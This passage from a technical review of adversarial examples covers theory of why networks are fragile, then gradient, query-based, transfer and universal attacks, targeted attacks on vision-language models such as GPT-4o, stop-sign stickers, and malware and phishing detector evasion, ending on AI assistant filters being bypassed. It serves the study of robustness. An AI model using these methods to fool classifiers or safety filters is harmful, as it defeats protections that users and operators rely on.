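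Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations for data that come in clusters. Their data have $k$ cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and nearly at right angles to the others. Every cluster belongs to one of two categories, and an input is a centre plus normally distributed noise. The centres are far apart, so a robust classifier ought to be possible, and one can write it down. It has one neuron per cluster, with

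$$w_j = \frac{4\mu_j}{d}, \qquad b_j = -2, \qquad v_j = y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$, either $+1$ or $-1$. At the centre of cluster $j$, neuron $j$ has the value $4 - 2 = 2$, while every other neuron is at about $-2$ and therefore off.

Suppose there are 3,072 dimensions and 100 exactly perpendicular centres, and ignore the noise. Two centres are about 78 apart. In the network just described, any change shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2 \approx 27.7$ leaves the right neuron on and the other 99 off, so the answer stays correct. A linear classifier that adds up all the centres, with $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_q y_q \mu_q$, also classifies every centre correctly, with a score of $+1$ or $-1$. But small movements along all 100 centres add up in its score, so a change of length $\sqrt{d/k} \approx 5.5$ is enough to bring any of these scores to zero.

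Frei and colleagues proved that networks trained by gradient flow behave like the second classifier. If the training set is somewhat larger than the number of clusters, the networks classify new inputs correctly with high probability. But if each category also has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the answer on nearly all of those inputs. This change gets smaller relative to the distance between clusters as the number of clusters grows.

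Apart from its sign, the harmful change depends on the cluster centres and not on the particular input or network. This would explain why an attack on one network often works on another. A wider network doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any number of neurons. The training set does contain the information needed for robustness, because when the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands changes of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

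### Averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when ordinary gradient descent trains such a network for a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive neuron approach a multiple of the average of the positive cluster centres. The same holds for negative neurons and the negative centres. Each centre is a robust feature in this setting, but their average, though predictive, is not robust. Training can therefore produce a non-robust feature out of robust ones, which would be another way for the two kinds to become entangled.

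Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent this. If the training labels identify the cluster and not just the category, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single centre, and the resulting two-category classifier is robust to changes proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves, since a network can identify the clusters correctly and still be fragile. Li and colleagues constructed such a network, but gradient descent avoids that solution.

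To test the idea on photographs, they merged the first five CIFAR-10 categories (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) into one category and the other five into another. They trained one ResNet18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. To compare the two, they added up the second network's five scores on each side and used the difference as its two-way answer. The network trained on ten labels had the higher robust accuracy as the attack budget grew, under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the same held for telling odd from even handwritten digits. In a separate experiment, they replaced the last layer of a pre-trained network with a small two-layer network. With two labels, the small network's weights pointed about equally towards all five categories on their side, while with ten labels each set of weights matched one category.

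This supports the theory, but averaging across labelled categories can only be part of the problem. The lowest-ranked network on RobustBench learned from all ten CIFAR-10 labels and still has no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit. A category such as "dog" may contain many unlabelled clusters, such as breeds and poses, which the network could average in the same way. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the rest of the weakness.

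Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the neurons and left the labels as they were. They replaced each neuron's output with

$$\frac{[\max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)]^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ordinary output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. The neuron then responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights, and early in training the inputs closest to that direction have the most influence on how the weights turn. With $p = 1$, all inputs that activate a neuron influence it equally, so its weights turn towards the average of those inputs.

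In their setting the centres have length 1. The averaged classifier fails against changes slightly larger than $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ clusters, while the classifier with one neuron per cluster withstands changes of up to about 0.71 for any $K$. Min and Vidal proved both results, but only conjectured that gradient flow reaches these classifiers. Li and colleagues have since proved the conjecture for $p = 1$ in a slightly different setting. In simulations with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with $p = 1$ learned the averages and networks with $p = 3$ learned the individual centres.

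The change also made small networks more robust at classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, and slightly improved their clean accuracy. But the neurons in these networks did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. The networks' internal representations of different digits collapsed together less when $p$ was larger, and the paper conjectures that this is why robustness improved.

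All these proofs are about two-layer networks and idealised data, with clusters that are nearly perpendicular to one another and limited in number. For $k$ clusters, the proof of feature averaging also requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which would mean 10 billion dimensions for 10 clusters if the constant were 1. Simulations with 10 clusters still showed averaging at only 3,072 dimensions, and raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 didn't remove it. The averaging did depend on a small step size and small starting weights. The proofs show that training can produce a fragile network even when robust solutions exist, but it is still unknown how much of the fragility of deep image networks arises this way.

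### Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Other theorems don't involve training. They rest on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't extremely small lies close to almost every point.

A sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions shows how strong the effect is. Each coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. Its errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole, and that cap begins only 0.042 above the equator. Even then, half of all points are within about 0.042 of an error and 99% are within 0.084, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

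Better accuracy helps little. If the classifier is wrong on only one point in 10 million, half of the sphere is still within 0.094 of an error. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 has little more than doubled the distance.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to a task in which the two categories are concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. It proved that any classifier that is wrong on a small constant fraction of a sphere has errors within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a typical point. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the argument to any data distribution that is concentrated in this sense. Both results assume that the classifier already makes some errors.

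Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped that assumption and instead limited how tightly the data may cluster. Let $V$ be the highest density of a category compared with a uniform spread over the sphere, and suppose the classifier assigns that category at most half of the sphere. Then the share of the category's inputs that the classifier gets right, and that have no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, is at most

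$$V e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With $n = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponential is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If the category is at most 100 times as dense as a uniform spread, at most about 0.002% of its inputs are safe. But if the category fits into less than one part in 4.7 million of the sphere, $V$ is so large that the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the fraction of safe inputs.

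Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth function produces all the data from a long list of normally distributed random numbers. A small change to those numbers can then usually move an input into another category, wherever the boundary is drawn. The result depends on the function being smooth. If the real categories are well separated, the function has to change steeply somewhere between them, so a small change to the random numbers may cause a large change to the image.

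The theorems are correct, but they may not apply to photographs. Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a category confined to a small region can lie far from every other category. As Min and Vidal note, Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small-volume part of the input space. Concentration alone isn't sufficient, because two categories could occupy small adjacent regions. But in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues' proof, the categories are also well separated, and a robust classifier exists.

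Related results replace the assumptions about the data with the assumption that the network's weights are random. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that in certain random ReLU networks, a small change to almost any fixed input can flip the answer. Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues extended this to two-layer networks in general and then to deeper ones. Daniely and Mehalel (2025) used a concentration result for rotations to prove it for several kinds of random convolutional network, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. As Frei and colleagues point out, these proofs can't account for adversarial examples in trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. But they do suggest that networks are fragile before training, so training would have to remove the weakness.

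### How much of image space a network claims

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) think that earlier work looked at the wrong dimension. The number of input values is fixed and the dimension of natural images is low, and neither can explain why some networks are more robust than others. They measured instead the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a category, which they call its perceptual manifold:

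$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}.$$

To sample this set, they start from an image of noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image step by step along the gradient that raises the probability of category $c$, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. They repeat this from new noise to get up to a million images per category.

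Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This equals 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and $D$ if they vary equally along all of them. A second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In high dimension the two distances are almost equal, and the closer they are, the higher the estimated dimension. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

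The participation ratios below compare the networks' regions with real photographs. CLIP is a network that matches images to written descriptions, and LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Network | Images | Values per image | Network's region | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small inputs | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
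| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size inputs | LSUN | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

By the neighbour method, natural CIFAR-10 images have about 20 dimensions, and the WideResNet's regions have at least 500. For CLIP, the researchers required a similarity of 0.6 between image and description. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 with a short description, yet the images the researchers found still looked like noise. A meaningless string of letters gave regions of the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

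Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network confidently assigns exponentially more images to a category than people would. They call this exponential misalignment and propose that it causes adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" region spreads through nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

A simple model makes the link between dimension and distance precise. If a region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

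$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In simulations with $D = 3072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, compared with 512 between two random points. The trend is as predicted, but the size of the effect isn't enough. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. Real networks' regions must lie much closer to photographs than the ellipsoids do to random points.

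### The test on 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from other inputs. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 ranges from 0% to over 70%. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten categories, fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. In the most robust networks it was about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for natural images. The squared distance from random noise to the region rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and a set of ImageNet networks showed both trends.

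Dimension also varied widely between categories within a single network. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the sampled images was recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from these three categories looked like the animals. This resemblance is perhaps the most striking result in the paper, because the sampling started from noise and nothing in it favours realistic images.

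There are several reasons to doubt that this correlation shows high dimension causes the weakness. One is that the sampling method ties dimension closely to distance. If a network's region lies right next to every noise image, the sampling stops almost where it began, and the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the standard network's figure of about 3,060 mostly reflects how close its regions are to random images. That closeness is a real finding, but the figure is not independent evidence about the regions' shape. In the strict mathematical sense, the region of any such network has the full 3,072 dimensions unless it is empty, because a small enough change in any direction to an image inside it leaves the probability above 0.9.

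The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because standard networks reach it easily, while robust networks reach it only on unusual images. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about the test images they classify correctly, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than one before turning them into probabilities would leave its answers and its true robust accuracy unchanged, but fewer inputs would pass the threshold and the measured region would shrink. Dimension measured this way therefore can't by itself be what makes a network fragile.

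The sample of networks is also limited. Most of the robust networks were trained with variants of adversarial training, which changes a network's confidence, the features it uses and the shape of its regions all at once. The researchers left out networks that hide their gradients, and for two combinations of network and category the sampling never reached the threshold. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of its regions. The natural test would be to lower that dimension without showing the network any attacked images, hold its confidence fixed, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

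Salvatore and colleagues claim only that lower dimension is probably necessary for robustness, and the data are consistent with that. They also argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks compress their whole regions. But a network that stopped using thousands of faint patterns would respond to fewer directions, so a change of features could also cause this compression. The measurements describe the weakness across all of image space, whereas most earlier work covered only the space near the data, but they don't yet show what causes it.

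### What human vision shows

People easily recognise cats and trucks in photographs altered by 8/255. The theorems apply to any classifier, including the human visual system, so if their assumptions held for natural images, people would also make errors within that small distance of nearly every input. Either natural images don't satisfy those assumptions, or people have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

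The second possibility is hard to dismiss because attackers can compute a network's gradient and follow it to an error, but no one can do that with a brain. Salvatore and colleagues are careful to say that networks are far less robust than human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. A fair comparison would allow only attacks made without access to the target, and networks would also do better under that condition.

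Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried such an attack on people. They added a stage to each of a group of image networks to imitate the eye's blurring away from the centre of gaze, then altered pictures in ways that fooled the group at once. They flashed each picture for less than a tenth of a second, covered it with a random pattern, and asked people to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on control pictures, which carried the same change turned upside down, so the errors didn't come merely from a loss of picture quality.

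The budget in that experiment was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the change was visible on close inspection. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) later found that even with unlimited time and much smaller changes, people asked which of two pictures looks more like the attacker's category slightly favour the one altered towards it. This is very different from the behaviour of standard networks, which confidently call a dog a truck, but it suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same patterns and differ partly in degree.

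Human vision is therefore good evidence that some classifier can resist the changes that defeat today's networks, but weaker evidence that one can resist every small change. It also offers little guidance on how to build such a classifier, because people learn from moving scenes and handling objects, not by fitting labels to still images.

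## How attackers find and use misclassified inputs

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can use its gradient to find an error close to almost any input. Someone attacking a commercial product usually sees only its outputs, which may be scores or just a label, and the owner may notice thousands of odd queries. Researchers have developed search methods for each of these situations that work well on ordinary networks in the laboratory. The methods have been less reliable against products in use, and the attackers whose work security companies have examined mostly used simpler tricks.

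### Following the gradient

To find an error, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes $\nabla_x L(w, x, y)$, which gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value grows. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big).$$

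This method takes a single gradient computation, and for a linear classifier with two categories it finds the worst-case change. The paper tested it on such a classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

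In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

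where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted input. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\Pi$ just clips each value to the range from $x_j - \varepsilon$ to $x_j + \varepsilon$, and then to the range an image can have. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget and runs for a fixed number of steps. An attacker who needs only one error can stop as soon as the label changes, and one who finds none can restart from another random point.

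A made-up classifier with two inputs shows how the two methods differ. Its score is

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 0.7 + 3(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + 10(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5),$$

and it answers "A" when the score is positive. The input $(0.5, 0.5)$ is correctly classified as A, with a score of 0.7. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2 and wants to lower the score, so each value moves against the sign of the score's gradient. At the starting point the gradient is $(3, 0.5)$, so the fast gradient sign method lowers both values and arrives at $(0.3, 0.3)$. The score there is 0.4, and the attack has failed.

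Projected gradient descent from the same starting point, with a step size of 0.1, goes like this:

| Step | Input | Gradient of the score there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | (2, −0.5) | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.5) | (3, −1.5) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.6) | not needed | −0.05 |

After the first step, the second part of the gradient has changed sign, so the attack starts raising $x_2$ instead of lowering it. The third step would lower $x_1$ to 0.2, which is over the budget, so the projection puts it back at 0.3. The score is now negative and the search can stop. A test using only the one-step attack would have recorded this classifier as robust at this input.

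The same thing happens with real networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, using the usual budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. They also started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only the gradient would do little better. That seems to hold for the networks they tested, but some defences disrupt the gradient without removing the errors, so a fair test needs an attack adapted to the defence.

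The choice of software also matters. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change any attack found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these best results across a range of limits on the size of the change, with 100% for matching them at every limit. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size scored about 97.5%, and the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%.

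One of the two leading attacks scored only 77.5% when the researchers ran it from a different software library. When they measured distance as the sum of all the absolute changes, switching libraries lowered its score from 90.9% to about 26%. By default, the second library restarted the attack five times and the original only once, and the extra restarts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. A published robust accuracy can therefore be too high just because someone used a library's default settings.

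### Searching by queries

Many products don't reveal their weights but do return a score for each category. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, showed that an attacker can find errors from these scores by trial and error. Their method tries to lower the margin

$$f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x'),$$

which is the lead of the correct category over its closest rival. A negative margin means that the classifier has made a mistake.

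The $\ell_\infty$ version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which move each colour value up or down by the full budget, $\varepsilon$. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the change in the whole square to either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It keeps the new square only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first square covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 7 pixels wide, and by the end of the schedule the attack is changing single pixels. The attack stops at the first misclassification or after a set number of queries, which is 10,000 in the standard schedule.

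On ImageNet, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method of its kind, and it sometimes beat attacks that use the gradient. AutoAttack includes it because it doesn't use the gradient, so a defence that only disrupts gradients doesn't stop it. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the attack may need many queries on complex images. It also notes that the attack may be inefficient when targeted, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong category rather than any wrong category, as in an untargeted attack.

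If the product returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker can't tell whether the search is getting closer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get around this by working at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack first adds random noise to the image until the label changes. It then searches between the noisy image and the original for a point $x_t$ on the boundary, and tests many small random changes $u_b$ around it. In its simplest form, the estimate of the most useful direction is

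$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \rho\,u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\rho$ is a small distance and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. Directions that lead into the wrong category count in favour, and the others count against. The attack moves along $\hat g$, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats. Chen and colleagues found that this took far fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, but each query still yields just one yes-or-no answer. An owner who limits the number of queries, or watches for long runs of nearly identical images, makes this kind of search much harder.

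### Attacks made on a substitute

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute classifier and attacking that, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile patterns. Biggio and colleagues had already done this with PDF malware detectors. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the method against an image classifier hosted by an outside company, starting from very few images.

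They uploaded handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on its customers' data, and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design and weights they never saw. As attackers they began with 150 other digits and asked the classifier to label them. They trained a substitute network on the answers and used it to make new images,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde y}(x)\big),$$

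where $F_{\tilde y}$ is the substitute's output for the label that MetaMind had given. These images lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes quickly, so labels for them help to locate the boundary. Each round doubled the collection, and there were six rounds. When the researchers queried the classifier with random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful.

The finished substitute was only 81.20% accurate, but when the researchers used it to alter the test digits with the fast gradient sign method, at a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples succeeded. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundary roughly matches the target's. In *Transferability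 in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to attack classifiers from Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. These were real services, but the researchers had supplied the training data, and handwritten digits are an easy target at such a large budget.

Transfer is much weaker when the two networks differ in how fragile they are. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with images made on other networks. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when they attacked it directly, and 64.2% when they made the images with seven steps of projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy. With images made on a network with standard training, its accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% it scored on clean images.

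### One change for many inputs

All these methods look for a new change for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that alter a network's answer on most images. They wanted a change $v$ such that

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat k(x+v) \neq \hat k(x)\big) \geq 1 - \kappa,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the network's label for $x$, $\xi$ is the budget and $\kappa$ is the share of images that may keep their label. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a collection of images. If adding $v$ already changes an image's label, it moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would take the image across the boundary, adds that to $v$, and projects the result back within the budget. It goes through the collection again until $v$ changes enough of the labels.

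"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computes, for each of six networks, a single change that can be added to any image. Each change was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and could shift each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. When added to 50,000 other images, the changes altered between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. A change computed for one network also altered between 39.2% and 74.0% of another network's labels. (An altered label isn't always a new error, because the original label may have been wrong too.) For one network, a change computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of categories, altered more than 30% of the labels.

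The changes mostly pushed images into a few "dominant" labels, and the researchers suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space. The result fits the later proof by Frei and colleagues that a single direction, either added or subtracted, can cause nearly every input to be misclassified. The main benefit for an attacker is that all the computation happens in advance, so attacking a new image takes a single addition.

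| Method | What the attacker needs from the target | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Weights, or another way to get gradients | Misses errors that need a curved path |
| Projected gradient descent | Weights, or another way to get gradients | Fails if a defence disrupts the gradient |
| Square Attack | A score for each category | Up to thousands of queries per image |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | The label only | Many queries per image |
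| Substitute model | Labels for some inputs, or similar training data | Weak if the target is much more robust than the substitute |
| Universal perturbation | Weights of the target or of a similar network, and sample images | Doesn't work on every image |

### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are now old and small. Vision-language models have trained on far more images, so they might not have this weakness. They take an image and a written question and answer in words. A part called the vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the language model processes together with the question.

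Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. They assumed full access to the vision encoder, which is realistic for models that anyone can download. They ran 50 gradient steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The untargeted attack pushed the image's embedding away from the original's, while the targeted attack pulled it towards the embedding of another photograph chosen at random. Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

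| Model | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, somewhat more than the usual 8. The untargeted figures are very high, but they probably overstate the weakness a little, because the judge only had to decide that two one-sentence descriptions had different meanings. Zini and colleagues don't report how often random noise of the same size would produce that result. The targeted results are stronger evidence, since random noise would hardly ever make a model describe one particular unrelated photograph. Phi-3.5-Vision's low targeted rate may mean that the model is robust or that this attack doesn't suit it.

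Attackers can't access the encoders of large commercial models, so they have to develop an attack on other models and transfer it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used public encoders to alter images and reported targeted success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but they were among the leading ones at the time, so the result is good evidence that scale alone had not removed the weakness by early 2025.

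A more recent transfer attack, described in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026), altered driving videos using a public video encoder as the substitute. On one collection of videos, it succeeded 71% of the time against Video-LLaVA-7B, 84.2% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 46.2% against Dolphins, a model built for driving. On another collection, with 85 scenes, the rates were 83%, 96.5% and 47.1%.

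There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, Bin Jahlan and colleagues measured success by how few words the descriptions before and after the attack had in common, but two correct descriptions of the same street can use quite different words. Second, Video-LLaVA, unlike the other two models, was built on encoders from the same family as the substitute, so the attack on it was closer to one with inside access.

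A public contest in 2026 used a hidden model in its second phase. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in their *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe how 54 teams altered driving scenes, each with six camera images and a set of questions. In the first phase the teams attacked a known model. In the second, the organisers also ran the altered scenes through Dolphins without telling the teams which model it was. The score for each answer was

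$$(100 - \text{correctness}) \times \text{image similarity} \times 0.99^{\,k},$$

where $k$ is the number of characters that a team had added to the question.

The best score rose from 56.81 in the first phase to 76.63 in the second, but these aren't success rates, and the rise doesn't show that attacks on a hidden model work better. The formula doesn't subtract the errors a model makes on unaltered scenes, so every team scores high against a model that already answers badly. The rankings are more informative. The team that won the first phase came fifth in the second, so attacks tuned to one model did not keep their lead when a second model counted too. The overall winner combined local blurring with written characters drawn over the images, rather than making an invisible change to every pixel.

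### Stickers on road signs

An attacker on the street has to alter the object a car's camera sees, because they can't change the pixels inside the camera. The alteration has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of a sign. They confined it to areas shaped like stickers and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

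Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. The experiment became the best-known example of a physical attack, but it didn't test a car's own sign-recognition system. The researchers attacked their own classifier, knew its weights, and gave it images already cropped to the sign.

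In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the sign recognition systems of several commercial vehicles against such attacks from earlier academic papers. One function of one system failed every time, so a laboratory attack can work on a commercial product. But the attacks didn't generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than the earlier papers had suggested.

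The researchers think a major reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed its location. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames and the camera records 30 frames as the car approaches. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden throughout in only about 21% of approaches, because one correct frame is enough for the system to register it. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that fools the classifier in just 10% of frames would register at least once in about 96% of approaches. Real frames resemble one another, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect. A classifier's error rate on single images can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate of the whole system.

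### Malware and phishing

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a general way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on a trained classifier. Its researchers studied how the product worked and found that it gave too much weight to material from a popular, harmless program. Malicious files that also contained this material could pass as safe. According to the firm, this worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for almost 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance confirmed a flaw and released a fix, but disputed that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances.

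Dalvi and colleagues had exploited essentially the same weakness 15 years earlier by adding legitimate-looking words to spam. Skylight Cyber's researchers had to understand the classifier to find the flaw, but exploiting it didn't require computing a gradient.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) includes a case study of phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector. The detector compared the appearance of web pages with those of well-known brands. The pages that evaded it showed simple changes, such as blurred, cropped or partly covered logos and unusual backgrounds. Someone with ordinary image-editing software could have made them all, though the study can't rule out that a few attackers used an algorithm, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made.

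More recently, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran detectors of this type on a much larger collection of about 451,000 real phishing sites. Some detectors that had scored well on curated data did much worse on the real sites. Many of the evasions were again simple, such as leaving out the logo. But some sites exploited the way a particular detector processes a page, and these attackers probably knew, or had worked out, something about that detector.

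Filters that guard AI assistants are trained classifiers too, and people have also found ways past them.

### How good the defences are

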